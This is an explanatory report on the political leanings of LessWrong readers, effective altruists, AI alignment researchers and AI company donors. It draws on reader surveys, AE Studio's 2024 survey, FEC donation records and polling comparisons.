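The organiser of the LessWrong census has compared the 2025 reader survey with the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running academic survey of American adults. The comparison lists readers as 65% Democratic, 10% Republican, 3% independent and 22% "other", against 28%, 26%, 44% and 3% in the GSS. The reader figures almost certainly describe ideology rather than party identification, so they aren't directly comparable with the GSS figures.

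The reader survey has two questions that could be confused. Slate Star Codex gives them as "Which of these political philosophies do you most identify with?" and, for Americans, "what party are you registered with?" The *2022 ACX Survey Results* also list political affiliation and American party separately. For the comparison, the organiser matched the "political affiliation" answers to party identification in the GSS. The "other" group includes libertarians, socialists and neoreactionaries, which confirms that these answers came from the philosophy question.

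The 65% therefore most likely combines readers who chose "liberal" with those who chose "social democratic", and the 10% is probably mostly conservatives. The organiser's notes do not mention excluding readers outside the United States either. A social democrat in Berlin would count as a Democrat, and a British Conservative as a Republican. An American who calls herself liberal but has never joined a party would also count as a Democrat, although the GSS might record her as an independent.

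The organiser warned readers to be suspicious of the whole analysis, which relied heavily on code that an AI model wrote for someone new to working that way. A different part of it has a more serious flaw. To convert the ten-point reader scale to the seven-point GSS scale, the code ranked readers from left to right and spread them across the seven points according to rank:

*converted score = 1 + 6 × (share of readers further left)*

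A reader in the exact middle of the ranking gets 1 + 6 × 0.5 = 4, which is "moderate" on the GSS scale, even if every reader is a communist. The method therefore removes the difference between the two groups that the comparison was meant to measure. The organiser acknowledged that the method was statistically unsound.

The registration question, limited to Americans, would give a better estimate of the party balance. About 5,500 readers let Alexander publish their answers, but Astral Codex Ten notes that the public file leaves out some political questions that could get people into trouble.

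The 2022 LessWrong census asked Americans about their party, but *2022 Survey Results* gives two versions of the results. Both list 36 Democrats, but one lists two Republicans among 53 answers (67.9% Democrats) and the other lists seven Republicans among 66 answers (54.5% Democrats). It also reports voting twice, with the numbers for "yes" and "no" swapped, so at least some of the tables contain copying errors. Democrats clearly outnumbered Republicans among these respondents, but the ratio could be anywhere from about five to one to eighteen to one.

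### Have rationalists moved to the right?

One LessWrong member wrote that the community was becoming right-wing, then retracted this as an overstatement but maintained that it had shifted slightly to the right. The member had noticed more links to right-wing writers such as Richard Hanania, less trust in government and more enthusiasm for free markets. Interest in raising birth rates also seemed to be reopening arguments about abortion and gay rights that the community had once settled.

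Another member doubted that there had been a recent shift, because the share of liberals in the LessWrong census had stayed about the same over the years. This member guessed that fewer American rationalists now vote Republican because of Trump. The member added that rationalists were already discussing Yarvin and the libertarian economist Bryan Caplan long ago, and that the typical rationalist already had strong libertarian sympathies ten years earlier.

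The first member then asked whether the right-wing share could have risen from 15% to 20% in a decade. The second member thought a change this small could easily happen without any particular cause.

The LessWrong census is too small to detect such a change reliably. Even with random samples, chance could produce a gap of about five points between the 2011 census and the 258 people who answered the question in 2024. But the census can rule out a large shift if its respondents are typical. Libertarians, conservatives and reactionaries together made up 35% in 2011, 38% in 2022, 28% in 2023 and 34% in 2024, with no clear trend.

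The only census result that suggests a shift to the right is the rise in the conservative share from 2.0% in 2023 to 5.0% in 2024, or from 10 people to 13. Conservatives and reactionaries together numbered 16 in both years, but their combined share nearly doubled because the number of other respondents fell by about half. Conservatives may have become more common on LessWrong, or the same few people may have kept answering while others lost interest.

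The blog's reader surveys show no shift on the left–right scale. The right half of the scale had 31.9% of readers in 2017 and just over 30% in 2024. Chance would rarely account for a change of more than two points in samples this large, so a five-point rise, such as from 15% to 20%, should have been visible.

However, the readers' average age rose from 30.6 in 2017 to 37.6 in 2025, so many later respondents are either the same readers grown older or older newcomers. In 2017, people who had read the blog for more than two years averaged 4.7 on the scale, slightly to the right of those who had arrived within the past year, at 4.3. Alexander guessed that he had gained some conservative readers when he wrote more about the far right. The overall result could therefore stay stable while long-time readers move right and new readers arrive from the left, or the reverse.

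The rise in Trump's favourability is better evidence of a recent shift, since it comes from two surveys a year apart with almost the same number of respondents. But it involves about 3% of readers, and it measures opinion of one politician just after he won an election. A reader can come to think better of Trump without changing position on the scale, and more than nine in ten still did not view him favourably.

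People who judge the community by what they read online may also think it is further right than the surveys show. In 2017, readers who never commented on the blog averaged 4.5 on the political scale, and those who commented at least once a month averaged 5.1. The 45 people who commented many times a week were the only group to the right of the midpoint, with an average of 6.3. Alexander suggested that conservatives might comment more because they found more to disagree with.

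In 2025 he described a similar gap on Astral Codex Ten. The comment section seemed full of demands for tougher punishment whenever crime came up, yet 86% of survey respondents wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter, and 66% wanted a month or less even for someone caught ten times. The discussion could move to the right while members' politics stay the same if right-wing members have become more talkative or others have gone quiet. The member who saw a shift had mentioned a growing silence around some left-wing topics.

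The *2022 ACX Survey Results* also include a question about how readers' politics had changed over the previous ten years. The answers depend on memory, but they would help to show whether a political shift in the readership came from readers changing their minds or from a change in who reads the blog.

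## What is known about people who work on AI safety?

The best evidence on the politics of AI safety researchers is a small survey from spring 2024 that did not include people who work on policy. AE Studio, a for-profit company that does some alignment research (technical work on getting AI systems to do what their developers intend), asked people in the field about their personalities, moral values, politics and views on AI. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports about 125 responses. About 55% of respondents called themselves progressive to some extent, and four called themselves conservative.

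The other respondents, about 42%, chose neither side and held a wide range of views. Many wrote in labels so unusual that AE Studio "somewhat crudely" grouped them under "Other". The progressive majority is smaller than the 70% who leaned left in that year's EA Survey, but conservatives are about as rare in both surveys.

### How AE Studio found its respondents

AE Studio recruited almost all respondents by posting a link to a Google Form on LessWrong. It promised to give $40 to a charity for each respondent who had current grant funding for alignment research. It gave $3,720, which implies that 93 respondents had such funding and about 30 did not.

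Respondents named about two dozen organisations they worked for, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Redwood Research, and 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. Google DeepMind, one of the largest employers in the field, is not on the list, though some respondents kept their employer private. A single reply was enough to put an organisation on the list, so the list is better evidence of how widely the survey reached than of how balanced its sample was.

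One reader of the results, who had started the survey and given up, expected the respondents to be mostly junior and less involved, because busy researchers would not spend time on a form from a little-known company. AE Studio answered that the survey took about 15 minutes, so the $40 donation valued people's time at $160 an hour. It added that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work and 75% had done it for more than a year. These figures make it unlikely that most respondents were outsiders, but they might still have been junior, since only about 40% had been involved for two years or more.

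Another reader had heard about the survey in the Slack chat of AI Safety Camp, a programme in which teams try out research projects. The camp was short of money at the time, and this reader took the survey largely to send the camp $40, despite being unsure whether they counted as an alignment researcher. AI Safety Camp received the most donations, from 37 of the 93 eligible respondents.

The same reader found that answers to the political questions varied with experience. Around 55% of respondents who had published a paper supported pausing AI development, compared with about 75% of those who had not. However, this difference is about AI policy, and the reader gave no figures on left or right leanings.

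AE Studio replied that the camp's public appeal for funds may explain why so many people chose it, and that only seven of the 124 respondents had said they were involved with the camp. AE Studio preferred not to exclude anyone, so it published the anonymised data with a tool that lets readers filter the answers. It said its main results held up under such filters.

More than seven people may have come through the chat, since former participants had no particular reason to name the camp as their organisation. But this matters little for the conservative share. If we drop all 37 people who sent their donation to the camp, at most four of the remaining 87 (4.6%) are conservatives. The progressive share of those 87 is less certain, at 36% if all 37 people dropped were progressive and 78% if none were, although both extremes are unlikely.

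### What four conservatives in 125 can show

Four in 125 is 3.2%. The usual shortcut for a 95% interval is

*share ± 1.96 × √(share × (1 − share) / sample size)*

which gives 0.1% to 6.3%. This formula works badly when the count is so small. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for small shares, runs from about 1% to 8%. At the upper end, a true share of 8% would put ten conservatives in an average random sample of 125, and only about one sample in 40 would contain four or fewer.

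The interval covers only sampling error, and AE Studio's respondents were volunteers, not a random sample. Nobody knows whether conservatives and others responded at different rates. If conservatives were half as likely to respond, the same four replies would imply a true share of about 6%. If they were a quarter as likely, it would be about 12%, well above the top of the interval.

Such an error is possible because most of the field did not take part. The 93 funded respondents equal about 15% of the 600 full-time technical workers that the *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis* counted in 2025, and many of those 600 will have joined after the survey closed.

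### Why effective altruists look more progressive

AE Studio ran a parallel survey of effective altruists who did not work on technical alignment. About 80% of the roughly 250 respondents called themselves progressive, and two called themselves conservative.

The 25-point gap in the progressive share is far too large to be due to sampling chance. The conservative shares, 3.2% and 0.8%, are harder to compare because they come from only six people in total. If conservatives were equally common in both groups, chance alone would put at least four of the six in the smaller sample about one time in ten.

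Gender can't explain the whole gap between the two groups. Men outnumbered women by almost nine to one among the alignment researchers and by about two to one among the effective altruists. But even if every woman in both samples were progressive and every man were not, the difference in gender balance would produce a gap of only about 23 points.

How AE Studio recruited respondents may matter more. It reached the alignment researchers through LessWrong and the effective altruists through separate channels, mainly the EA Forum. In the 2024 LessWrong census, liberals, social democrats and socialists together made up 57% of those who chose a label, and conservatives made up 5%. The shares among alignment researchers were nearly identical. People who work on alignment may have much the same politics as other LessWrong users. Or the survey may have reached only the alignment researchers who use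 LessWrong, in which case the politics of the rest are unknown.

Respondents' answers about moral values fit the political labels fairly well. AE Studio used a questionnaire that scores people on traditionalism, compassion and liberty. Alignment researchers scored low on traditionalism and high on compassion, and their liberty scores formed a rough bell curve centered near the middle of the scale. The effective altruists showed the same general pattern but scored significantly higher on compassion and significantly lower on liberty.

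Conservatives usually score higher than progressives on traditional values, so we would expect a group with few conservatives to score low. People who care a lot about liberty may also prefer "libertarian" or a label of their own to "progressive", which could account for some of the 42% who chose neither side. The scores are a useful check because respondents did not have to name a political side. But they come from the same 125 people, so they can't correct for who was missing from the sample.

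AE Studio trained a simple statistical model to predict respondents' opinions from their personality and moral scores. Of these scores, liberty was the most useful for predicting whether someone supported a pause in AI development. More than 60% of alignment researchers supported a pause or a dramatic slowdown.

### Later surveys have not asked

No survey published since then appears to have asked AI safety or AI governance staff about their politics. The EA Survey asks about both politics and causes, but the latest published comparison of the two seems to be from 2017. The 2024 LessWrong census did not separate out its alignment members.

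Surveys of machine-learning researchers in general are larger but are a poor substitute for surveys of people who work on AI safety. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) presents the views of 524 people who had published at leading conferences. Respondents had a lot of trust in scientific and international organisations to shape AI in the public interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and little in Facebook, Chinese technology companies or national militaries. They overwhelmingly opposed AI researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but were less opposed to other military uses, especially logistics.

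Researchers who gave these answers need not lean left, though an American might guess that they do. Many libertarians also distrust the military, and someone can trust international organisations while voting for a centre-right party. A strong majority of the researchers also wanted AI safety research to have more priority, so most people who support this work do something else for a living. Even a good measure of their ideology would not establish the politics of the much smaller group who work on safety full time.

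### What donation records show about AI company staff

Donation records measure political behaviour. Campaigns report the employers and occupations of their named donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Journalists have used these filings to count donations by AI company staff in the 2026 midterm cycle, which began in January 2025.

Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* (2026) counts donations made directly to campaigns up to the end of March 2026. Anthropic employees had made 302 donations worth more than $880,000. The average donor had given over $12,500, so only about 70 of the company's thousands of employees had donated. OpenAI employees had made 162 donations worth more than $300,000, and many of the largest donors seemed to work on safety.

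Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, extended the count to June 2026. It found that 45 Anthropic employees had given $254,000 to Alex Bores, a Democrat running for Congress in New York who had championed a state law on AI safety. Thirty-four Anthropic employees had given about $200,000 to Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco. At OpenAI, 16 employees had given to Bores and 17 to Wiener.

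Transformer, a publication about AI policy, also tracks donations connected to AI. Its *Anthropic* and *OpenAI* pages and a similar list for Google give totals by recipient. The following figures come from sorting the candidates by party.

| Employer | To Democratic candidates | To Republican candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $780,162 in 255 donations | None |
| OpenAI | $103,550 in 38 donations | None |
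| Google | $255,201 in 154 donations | $19,250 in 8 donations |

The tracker follows only recipients involved in political fights over AI, so it does not show how all of the staff's donations split by party. It would omit an employee's donation to a Republican senator with no particular interest in AI, or to a Democrat running on health care. Some of the most prominent supporters of AI regulation, including Bores and Wiener, were also running in heavily Democratic places. A Republican who wanted to help either of them because of their AI laws would have had to give to a Democrat.

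Most of the money from Anthropic's staff went to political committees instead of candidates. Of the $5.29 million in the tracker, about 32% went to Democratic candidates or committees that support them, 2% went to a Republican-focused committee, and 66% went to committees that work with both parties. The largest recipient was Public First, a bipartisan group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that Public First's committee passed $740,000 to a partner group that supports Democrats and $300,000 to one that supports Republicans. A donation to Public First therefore doesn't show which party the donor supports.

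A few Anthropic employees also gave directly to the Republican partner group, Defending Our Values. According to Transformer's figures, one person gave $100,000 to it and the same amount to its Democratic counterpart, Jobs and Democracy. That donor is probably trying to influence AI policy whichever party is in power, and the donations are weak evidence of how they vote.

Donations by AnthroPAC, a committee funded by Anthropic employees, also can't be read as the preferences of each employee who contributed, because the committee decides where the money goes. According to Transformer's *AnthroPAC* page, the committee had raised $403,937 by mid-October 2026 and given $198,250 to candidates by 1 December. Transformer had expected it to support both parties.

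### Dollars, donors and employers

One rich donor can account for most of a dollar total. Transformer's OpenAI page lists $12.6 million in donations. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $12.5 million of that to Leading the Future, a group that supports candidates of both parties who favour light regulation of AI. The other 38 donations on the page all went to Democrats, who therefore received 97% of the donations but less than 1% of the money.

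Mission Local later put the total from Brockman and his wife at $50 million, divided between Leading the Future and MAGA Inc., a committee that supports Donald Trump. Adding up dollars by party could therefore make OpenAI's workforce look strongly Republican, even though almost none of its employees took part. One donor could also skew the total for Google DeepMind, whose employees gave at least $320,000, including $250,000 from one person to Public First.

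Some published donation totals include people who don't work at Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats* counts the company's backers, and its total is more than thirty times the amount Transformer's tracker shows for employees.

The filings also contain errors. They list whatever employer the campaign reported, and Transformer found $17,500 in donations listed under OpenAI from someone who had left for Anthropic in 2024. Donors below the $200 reporting threshold are missing. If Republican employees tend to give less, or prefer not to have their names in a public database, the records will understate their numbers.

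Most employees do not appear in the filings, and there is no good way to infer their politics from those who do. Zhao Li, a political scientist at New York University, told Mission Local that the workers who appear are a subset with strong political opinions, enough money to act on them and, presumably, secure jobs.

A person's employer is also a poor indicator of whether they belong to the AI safety community. Anthropic's donors include recruiters, account executives and a tax manager as well as safety researchers. Google is far larger, and most of its staff don't work on AI safety. Job titles don't help much, because many donors at Anthropic are listed only as "member of technical staff", which could mean someone who studies alignment or makes the company's models faster.

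Finally, a Democratic lean among AI company staff may have little to do with AI safety. In *Big Tech Moves (Slightly) to the Right*, Pardes and Burke analysed donations by employees of Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta in what appears to be the 2022 midterm cycle. Only 15% went to Republicans, a larger share than in the previous two cycles. Showing that safety researchers are unusual would require comparing them with other technology workers in the same cycle, counting gifts to all candidates.

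Even less is public about organisations devoted to AI safety. Transformer mentions that employees of Redwood Research, the Alignment Research Center, 80,000 Hours and the funder Coefficient Giving have donated to Bores or Wiener, but it does not give totals. These organisations are much closer to the AI safety community than Google is, but they are small, so a count of their donors might cover only a handful of people and come close to revealing individuals' politics.

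### Nobody has surveyed AI policy staff

Conservatives were rare among the technical alignment researchers who answered a LessWrong post in 2024, and probably among alignment researchers who use the site. A modest majority of respondents were progressive, and a large minority were neither progressive nor conservative. It is uncertain how far this holds for the rest of the technical field or for people who have joined since.

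There appears to be no comparable survey or census of the estimated 500 people who work on AI policy, and the published donation counts don't separate them from other staff. AE Studio restricted its main survey to technical researchers. Its survey of effective altruists may have included some policy staff, but neither survey covered people who work on AI policy and aren't effective altruists.

The politics of technical researchers are an unreliable guide to those of policy staff because the two jobs attract different people. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, analysed the research interests of 719 applicants to its 2024 and early 2025 rounds who gave their gender. Interest skewed most towards women in AI governance and most towards men in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the inner workings of AI models. Women in the United States are more likely than men to be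 Democrats, which might make policy staff more left-wing than technical researchers. But organisations that lobby Congress, unlike technical laboratories, have good reason to hire people who have worked for Republicans.

Either effect could change the estimated share of conservatives in the whole field. Suppose 3.2% of the 600 technical workers are conservative, as in AE Studio's sample. Conservatives would then make up less than 2% of the field if none of the 500 policy workers are conservative, and about 11% if one in five are.

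## Is the skew larger than age and education would predict?

The skew is much larger than age and education would predict. By a rough calculation, Americans with the same mix of ages and degrees as effective altruists would be about 30% right-leaning and 38% left-leaning. Among US respondents to the 2022 EA Survey, 2.1% leaned right and 77% leaned left.

### The argument from youth and education

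A reader of *EA Survey 2022* suggested that the political gap was less worrying than it looked, because the movement is very young and young people in many countries lean left. Education could add to the effect, since Rethink Charity found in 2019 that 94% of respondents had a degree or were studying for one.

Moss, who co-wrote the 2022 results, replied that age could not explain much of the difference. Among Americans aged 18 to 29, about 34% were liberal, 23% conservative and 41% moderate. Postgraduates were 36% liberal and 27% conservative. The left-to-right ratio was about 1.5 to 1 in the younger group and 1.3 to 1 among postgraduates, compared with 37 to 1 among American effective altruists.

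Moss added that the movement's politics could explain its youth, rather than the other way around. If something about the movement appeals to liberals, it will attract more young people as a result.

### Newer figures for the public

The country has moved slightly to the left since then. Gallup's *U.S. Political Parties Historically Polarized Ideologically* puts American adults at 37% conservative, 34% moderate and 25% liberal in 2024. Gallup's *New High of 45% in U.S. Identify as Political Independents* (2026) puts them at 35%, 33% and 28% in 2025, the smallest conservative lead over liberals in annual averages since 1992.

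Neither Gallup report splits ideology by age or education, but Pew Research Center splits party affiliation by both. *Party Affiliation Fact Sheet (NPORS)* (Nadeem, 2026) reports that 54% of adults under 30 identify with or lean towards the Democrats and 38% the Republicans. In 2024 the same age group was 46% Democratic and 47% Republican, so a comparison with young adults depends a lot on the year chosen. The Republican share among postgraduates has been steadier, staying between 31% and 36% in every year since 2020.

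YouGov's *Political Viewpoint* is the closest match to the EA Survey's wording. It asked 3,288 American citizens to place themselves on a scale from "far left" through "center-left", "center" and "center-right" to "far right". YouGov ran it in November and December 2024, while Rethink Priorities was sending out that year's EA Survey. Overall, 26% placed themselves left of center, 34% right of center and 24% in the center, and 15% were not sure.

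| Group | Left, liberal or Democratic | Right, conservative or Republican | Left to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| US respondents to the EA Survey, 2022 | 77% | 2.1% | 37 to 1 |
| US adults, ideology, 2025 | 28% | 35% | 0.8 to 1 |
| Under 30, party with leaners, 2026 | 54% | 38% | 1.4 to 1 |
| Postgraduates, party with leaners, 2026 | 61% | 34% | 1.8 to 1 |
| Democrats, left–right scale, 2024 | 61% | 9% | 6.8 to 1 |

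The last row perhaps gives the best sense of scale. American effective altruists placed themselves further left than Democrats did, even though their movement is open to people of any party. Technology workers can be compared only through their donations. Pardes and Burke found that 15% of donations from staff at four large technology companies went to Republicans, a ratio of nearly 6 to 1 against them.

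### Working out the expected share

To see what age alone would predict, we can multiply each age group's share of the community by the share of that group in the public that is right of center, and add up the results:

*expected right-leaning share = sum over groups of (share of community × right-leaning share of that group in the public)*

The EA Survey reports do not give data on American respondents in YouGov's age bands, so the community shares below are assumptions chosen to fit those respondents' average age of 31.8 in 2022.

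| Age | Assumed share of community | Right of center in the public | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 50% | 21% | 10.5 points |
| 30–44 | 40% | 33% | 13.2 points |
| 45–64 | 8% | 38% | 3.0 points |
| 65 and over | 2% | 39% | 0.8 points |
| Total | 100% | | 27.5% |

The same calculation for the left gives 27.3%, and about 18% would be unsure. The EA Survey percentages cover only people who gave an answer, so the comparison should exclude the unsure. Of the rest, 34% would be on the right and 33% on the left.

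Age alone therefore predicts an even split. On this scale, young Americans were less likely than older Americans to be on the right, but hardly more likely to be on the left. They were more often in the center or unsure.

Adjusting for education takes a second step because YouGov did not publish a breakdown by degree. In Rethink Charity's 2019 sample, the highest level of study was a master's or doctorate for 46% of respondents and a bachelor's degree for 42%. If each group had the party leanings that Nadeem reports, the community would be 39% Republican and 55% Democratic, compared with 43% and 47% for the public. That is about a fifth fewer Republicans per Democrat. If education shifts ideology by the same proportion, and does so equally at every age, the expected split becomes 30% right-leaning and 38% left-leaning, or about 1.3 left-leaning people for each right-leaning one.

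Different assumptions could move these numbers by several points, but not by enough to explain the skew. Even if every American effective altruist were under 30 and had a postgraduate degree, and education had the larger effect implied by Moss's figures for postgraduates, the expected right-leaning share would be about 17%, eight times the share in the survey.

Sex and race make the skew slightly harder to explain. About two-thirds of respondents in 2022 were men and 76% were white. In the general public, men lean Republican by 49% to 43%, and white adults by 54% to 39%. Sex matters even more for the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey, who were overwhelmingly male. Men under 30 lean Republican by 49% to 44%, and men from 30 to 49 are evenly divided, so youth poorly explains why a mostly male group has few conservatives.

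The comparison is weaker because YouGov's poll had no "libertarian" answer. Right-wing libertarians had to place themselves on the scale, and many would have chosen the right. But even if one in ten American effective altruists chose "libertarian" and all of them belonged on the right, only 12% of American effective altruists would lean right.

Self-placement could also be a poor guide to what young people believe. Pew Research Center's *The political typology by age*, which groups people by their values instead of their labels, puts 57% of adults under 30 left of center and 29% right of center. On YouGov's scale, only 28% of young adults chose a left-wing answer. But Pew's right-leaning share is nearly the same as YouGov's, which is 27% once the unsure are removed, and Pew's left-to-right ratio of about two to one is still far from 37 to 1.

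Unequal response rates to the EA Survey could not easily explain the gap either. Right-leaning members would have to respond at about a twentieth of everyone else's rate for a true share of 30% to appear as 2.1%.

### Religion, cities and elite universities

The calculation leaves out several traits that correlate with left-wing politics. We can estimate the most each could explain by making the extreme assumption that nobody with the trait leans right. The expected right-leaning share of 30% then falls in proportion to the share of members with the trait.

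| Trait | Share of respondents | Lowest expected right-leaning share |
|---|---|---|
| Attended a top-25 university | 18% in 2022, almost 30% in 2024 | 21% |
| Lives in the Bay Area, New York or Washington | About 41% of US respondents | 18% |
| Atheist, agnostic or non-religious | 80% | 6% |

Moss doubted that elite universities mattered much because so many respondents had not attended one. *EA Survey 2022* reports that 38% had attended a university in the global top 100 and 61.3% one outside the top 250. That leaves less than 1% for the 150 universities in between, so the 61.3% probably includes people with no ranked university on record. In 2024, almost 80% of those who named a university had attended one in the top 200. Moss's conclusion still holds, because even the higher figure for top-25 universities would leave an expected share of 21%.

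Being non-religious is the only one of the three traits common enough to account for most of the gap. It is also common among rationalists. In the LessWrong census, *2022 Survey Results*, 70.5% of respondents were atheists who did not consider themselves spiritual. Non-religious Americans lean left, but some are conservative or libertarian, so the true effect must be smaller than the table allows.

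Several traits together might explain more of the skew. If religion, place and occupation each independently halved the expected share, 30% would fall to just under 4%, close to the survey's result. But the traits overlap. A programmer in San Francisco is already less likely than most Americans to go to church, so each trait would lower the share by less once we had counted the others. A proper test, which no one appears to have published, would ask the same question of effective altruists and of non-religious, urban graduates of the same age.

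Even a perfect match would not show why the skew exists. For example, if the movement puts off religious people, adjusting for religion would hide one way it loses conservatives.

### Have fewer Republicans heard of it?

People can't join a movement they have never heard of, which could explain the skew. Rethink Priorities tested this explanation in April 2022 by surveying 6,130 Americans and weighting the responses to represent the population. Many people claim to recognise a term just because they know the words in it, so Rethink Priorities asked respondents to explain what effective altruism meant. *How many people have heard of effective altruism* reports the results under a permissive and a stringent reading of their explanations.

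| Group | Permissive | Stringent |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Independents | 7.7% | 2.9% |
| Republicans | 4.3% | 1.5% |
| All adults | 6.7% | 2.6% |

By the stringent measure of awareness, about twice as many Democrats as Republicans had heard of effective altruism. If members of both parties were equally likely to join once they had heard of it, the movement would have roughly two Democrats for every Republican.

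The true gap in 2022 may have been wider. Rethink Priorities thought that even the stringent reading counted some people who did not know the term. If these made up one percentage point of each party, the real figures would be 1.9% and 0.5%, or nearly 4 to 1. That is still far short of 37 to 1, and it is unclear whether the gap in awareness causes the skew in membership or results from it. People often hear about a movement from friends, so left-leaning members will mostly tell other left-leaning people about it.

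Education made a larger difference than party to whether people had heard of effective altruism. On the permissive reading, 11.7% of people with a graduate degree had heard of it, compared with 3.7% of those who had only finished high school. Some of the party gap may therefore be due to education, and if so, we can't simply multiply that gap by the earlier adjustment. People aged 18 to 24 were slightly less likely to know the term than those aged 25 to 44, so greater awareness among young people doesn't explain why the movement is young.

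Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 adults between February and April 2025 and found that awareness varied less by party than in the previous year's survey. Only about 1% of all adults met the stringent standard. If exposure were the main cause of the skew, we would expect newer members to be more politically balanced, but the EA Survey results for people who joined after 2024 are not out yet.

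### Do conservatives like the idea less?

Another reader of the 2022 results, a self-described center-right libertarian, listed the explanations that effective altruists tend to give for the skew: liberals are more altruistic, more open-minded, less religious, more concerned about distant strangers, or more utilitarian. The reader saw some truth in each, but could also imagine the movement leaning right if socially conservative libertarians had founded it out of frustration with wasteful government programmes.

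Some of these values are common in the movement. In Rethink Charity's 2019 survey, 80.7% of respondents favored consequentialism, the family of moral theories that judge actions by their results, but this doesn't show that conservatives reject it.

Better evidence comes from the 2025 Rethink Priorities survey, in which people who had not heard of effective altruism read a short description that mentioned evidence, cost-effective charities, global poverty, factory farming and risks from AI. Among Democrats, 67% responded positively and 4% negatively, compared with 50% and 10% among Republicans. Approval had fallen since 2024 in almost every group, with one of the largest drops among Republicans.

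A small difference in average enthusiasm can produce a large skew among the few people keen enough to join. Suppose enthusiasm follows a bell curve with the same spread in each party. For 67% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans to fall on the positive side, the average Democrat must be about 0.44 standard deviations more enthusiastic. About four Democrats in a thousand would then reach the level of enthusiasm that one Republican in a thousand reaches. Combined with the twofold gap in exposure, this gives roughly eight Democrats for every Republican.

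This is only an illustration, since real enthusiasm may not follow a bell curve and approving of a paragraph is very different from changing careers. But it suggests that exposure and interest together could produce much of the skew without anyone being turned away.

The theory that liberals care about a wider circle of beings fits AI safety less well than some other causes. One reader pointed out that an AI catastrophe would also harm people's own families and countries, so someone with narrower loyalties has just as much reason to work on AI safety. Religious conservatives might be more suspicious than average of AI and large technology companies. If breadth of concern were the main explanation, effective altruists who prioritise AI should be noticeably less left-wing than those who prioritise animals. Gertsch and Barnett's 2017 figures slightly support that prediction, but the difference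 on AI could be due to chance.

To separate values from presentation, Moss proposed using questions that don't sound liberal or conservative to measure whether conservatives in the general population score lower on attitudes related to effective altruism. He also suggested showing people different descriptions of the movement and comparing how liberals and conservatives react. The 2025 survey gave everyone the same description, so it can't show whether a different one would have appealed more to Republicans.

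### Do they feel unwelcome?

The center-right reader argued that people would take a similar imbalance in race or sex as a sign of discrimination. He or she said effective altruists should at least consider whether they recruit and keep too few conservatives. Another reader thought conservatives might feel less comfortable at the movement's social events than in its workplaces.

There is little direct evidence, because the movement's surveys reach so few people on the right. When surveyed about what they disliked in effective altruism, people complained that it was too "woke" or left-wing about twice as often as they complained that it was too capitalist, but there were very few complaints of either kind.

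Among people who took the 2022 survey, right-leaning respondents returned for the 2024 survey at about three-fifths the rate of left-leaning ones. If a group started out 30% right-leaning and lost members at those rates for four years, it would still be about 13% right-leaning. The average respondent in 2019 had been involved for 3.8 years. Unless right-leaning people leave much faster in their first months, most of the imbalance must already exist when people join. But the three-fifths figure is a rough estimate from very few people.

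The skew could also outlast its original causes, even if nobody treated conservatives badly. One reader noted that many people prefer groups that include a fair number of others like them, so a conservative who sees almost none may conclude that the movement isn't for people like her. The same reader guessed that right-leaning members mention their politics less often than left-leaning ones, which would make the movement look more left-wing to a newcomer than the survey suggests.

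The left-leaning share has been stable since 2017, which fits this account, but it would also be stable if the original causes were still at work. Moss proposed an experiment to test whether the community's political makeup itself puts people off. Researchers would tell one group about a conference with only liberal attendees and another about a conference with both liberals and conservatives, then compare how interested the groups were in getting involved. Neither this experiment nor the one on different descriptions appears to have been published.

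### Is "left" just a label for educated professionals?

One reader called the skew "an artifact", arguing that the survey mostly reflects effective altruists' status as educated urban professionals, who call themselves "left" or "center left" to show that they belong to that group. The reader described their actual ideology as a technocratic liberalism that would also suit a moderate Republican of the 1960s or a British Liberal Democrat.

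Research on American graduates gives this some support. Prinzing, a researcher quoted by PsyPost, says that for at least fifty years graduates have been to the left of other Americans on social issues but not on economic ones. On economic issues, graduates were slightly more conservative than adults with no college education. The LessWrong census found a similar mix of open views on immigration and abortion and slight scepticism about higher taxes.

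A study of 132 policy questions found that ideological differences by education grew between 2008 and 2024, partly because people with less education became more conservative, according to PsyPost's *The political realignment of America*. The questions covered taxes, health care, abortion and the environment, so graduates now differ from other Americans on policies as well as in the political labels they choose.

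*Beyond Red vs. Blue* (Kiley, Oliphant and colleagues, 2026) describes two highly educated groups on the left that would probably give similar answers to the EA Survey, so an effective altruist who ticks "left" could belong to either. "Leftward Progressives", the youngest of the report's nine groups, are critical of the economic system, and 66% like politicians who call themselves democratic socialists. "Loyal Liberals" trust institutions more and are less left-wing on economic policy.

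The label theory doesn't easily explain how far left the answers were, though. In 2022, 36.8% of respondents chose "left", and another reader asked why technocratic liberals would do that when "center left" was available. Being a well-off professional also isn't enough to make Americans avoid the right. In YouGov's poll, 31% of people with household incomes of $100,000 or more were left of center and 40% were right of center.

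The theory also concerns what the label means, so it could be true alongside any of the others. If effective altruists turned out to hold moderate views on taxes and regulation, that would change what we can infer about their policy views from "77% left-leaning", but it wouldn't explain why so few self-described conservatives have joined.

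## How do fellowships place people, and how do they report the party of the offices?

TechCongress' published placements come close to the even split it advertises. In 2025, seven of its fellows went to Democratic offices and seven to Republican ones. In 2026, eight went to Democratic offices, six to Republican ones and one to a House committee. TechCongress does not say which party's committee staff that fellow joined. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places people who work on AI and biotechnology policy, does not appear to publish a party split. A newspaper found nine of its fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

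### From application to host office

Applicants to TechCongress write an essay on their qualifications, another on their motives, and a memo on technology policy. According to TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources*, they also name two referees and send a résumé without their name or photograph, because the first round of review is anonymous. Those who pass have a 20-minute interview and then a 45-minute one, and TechCongress checks their references before making an offer. Selection takes eight to ten weeks. Party is not one of the published criteria, which include technical ability, professional achievements, communication skills and potential for leadership in technology policy.

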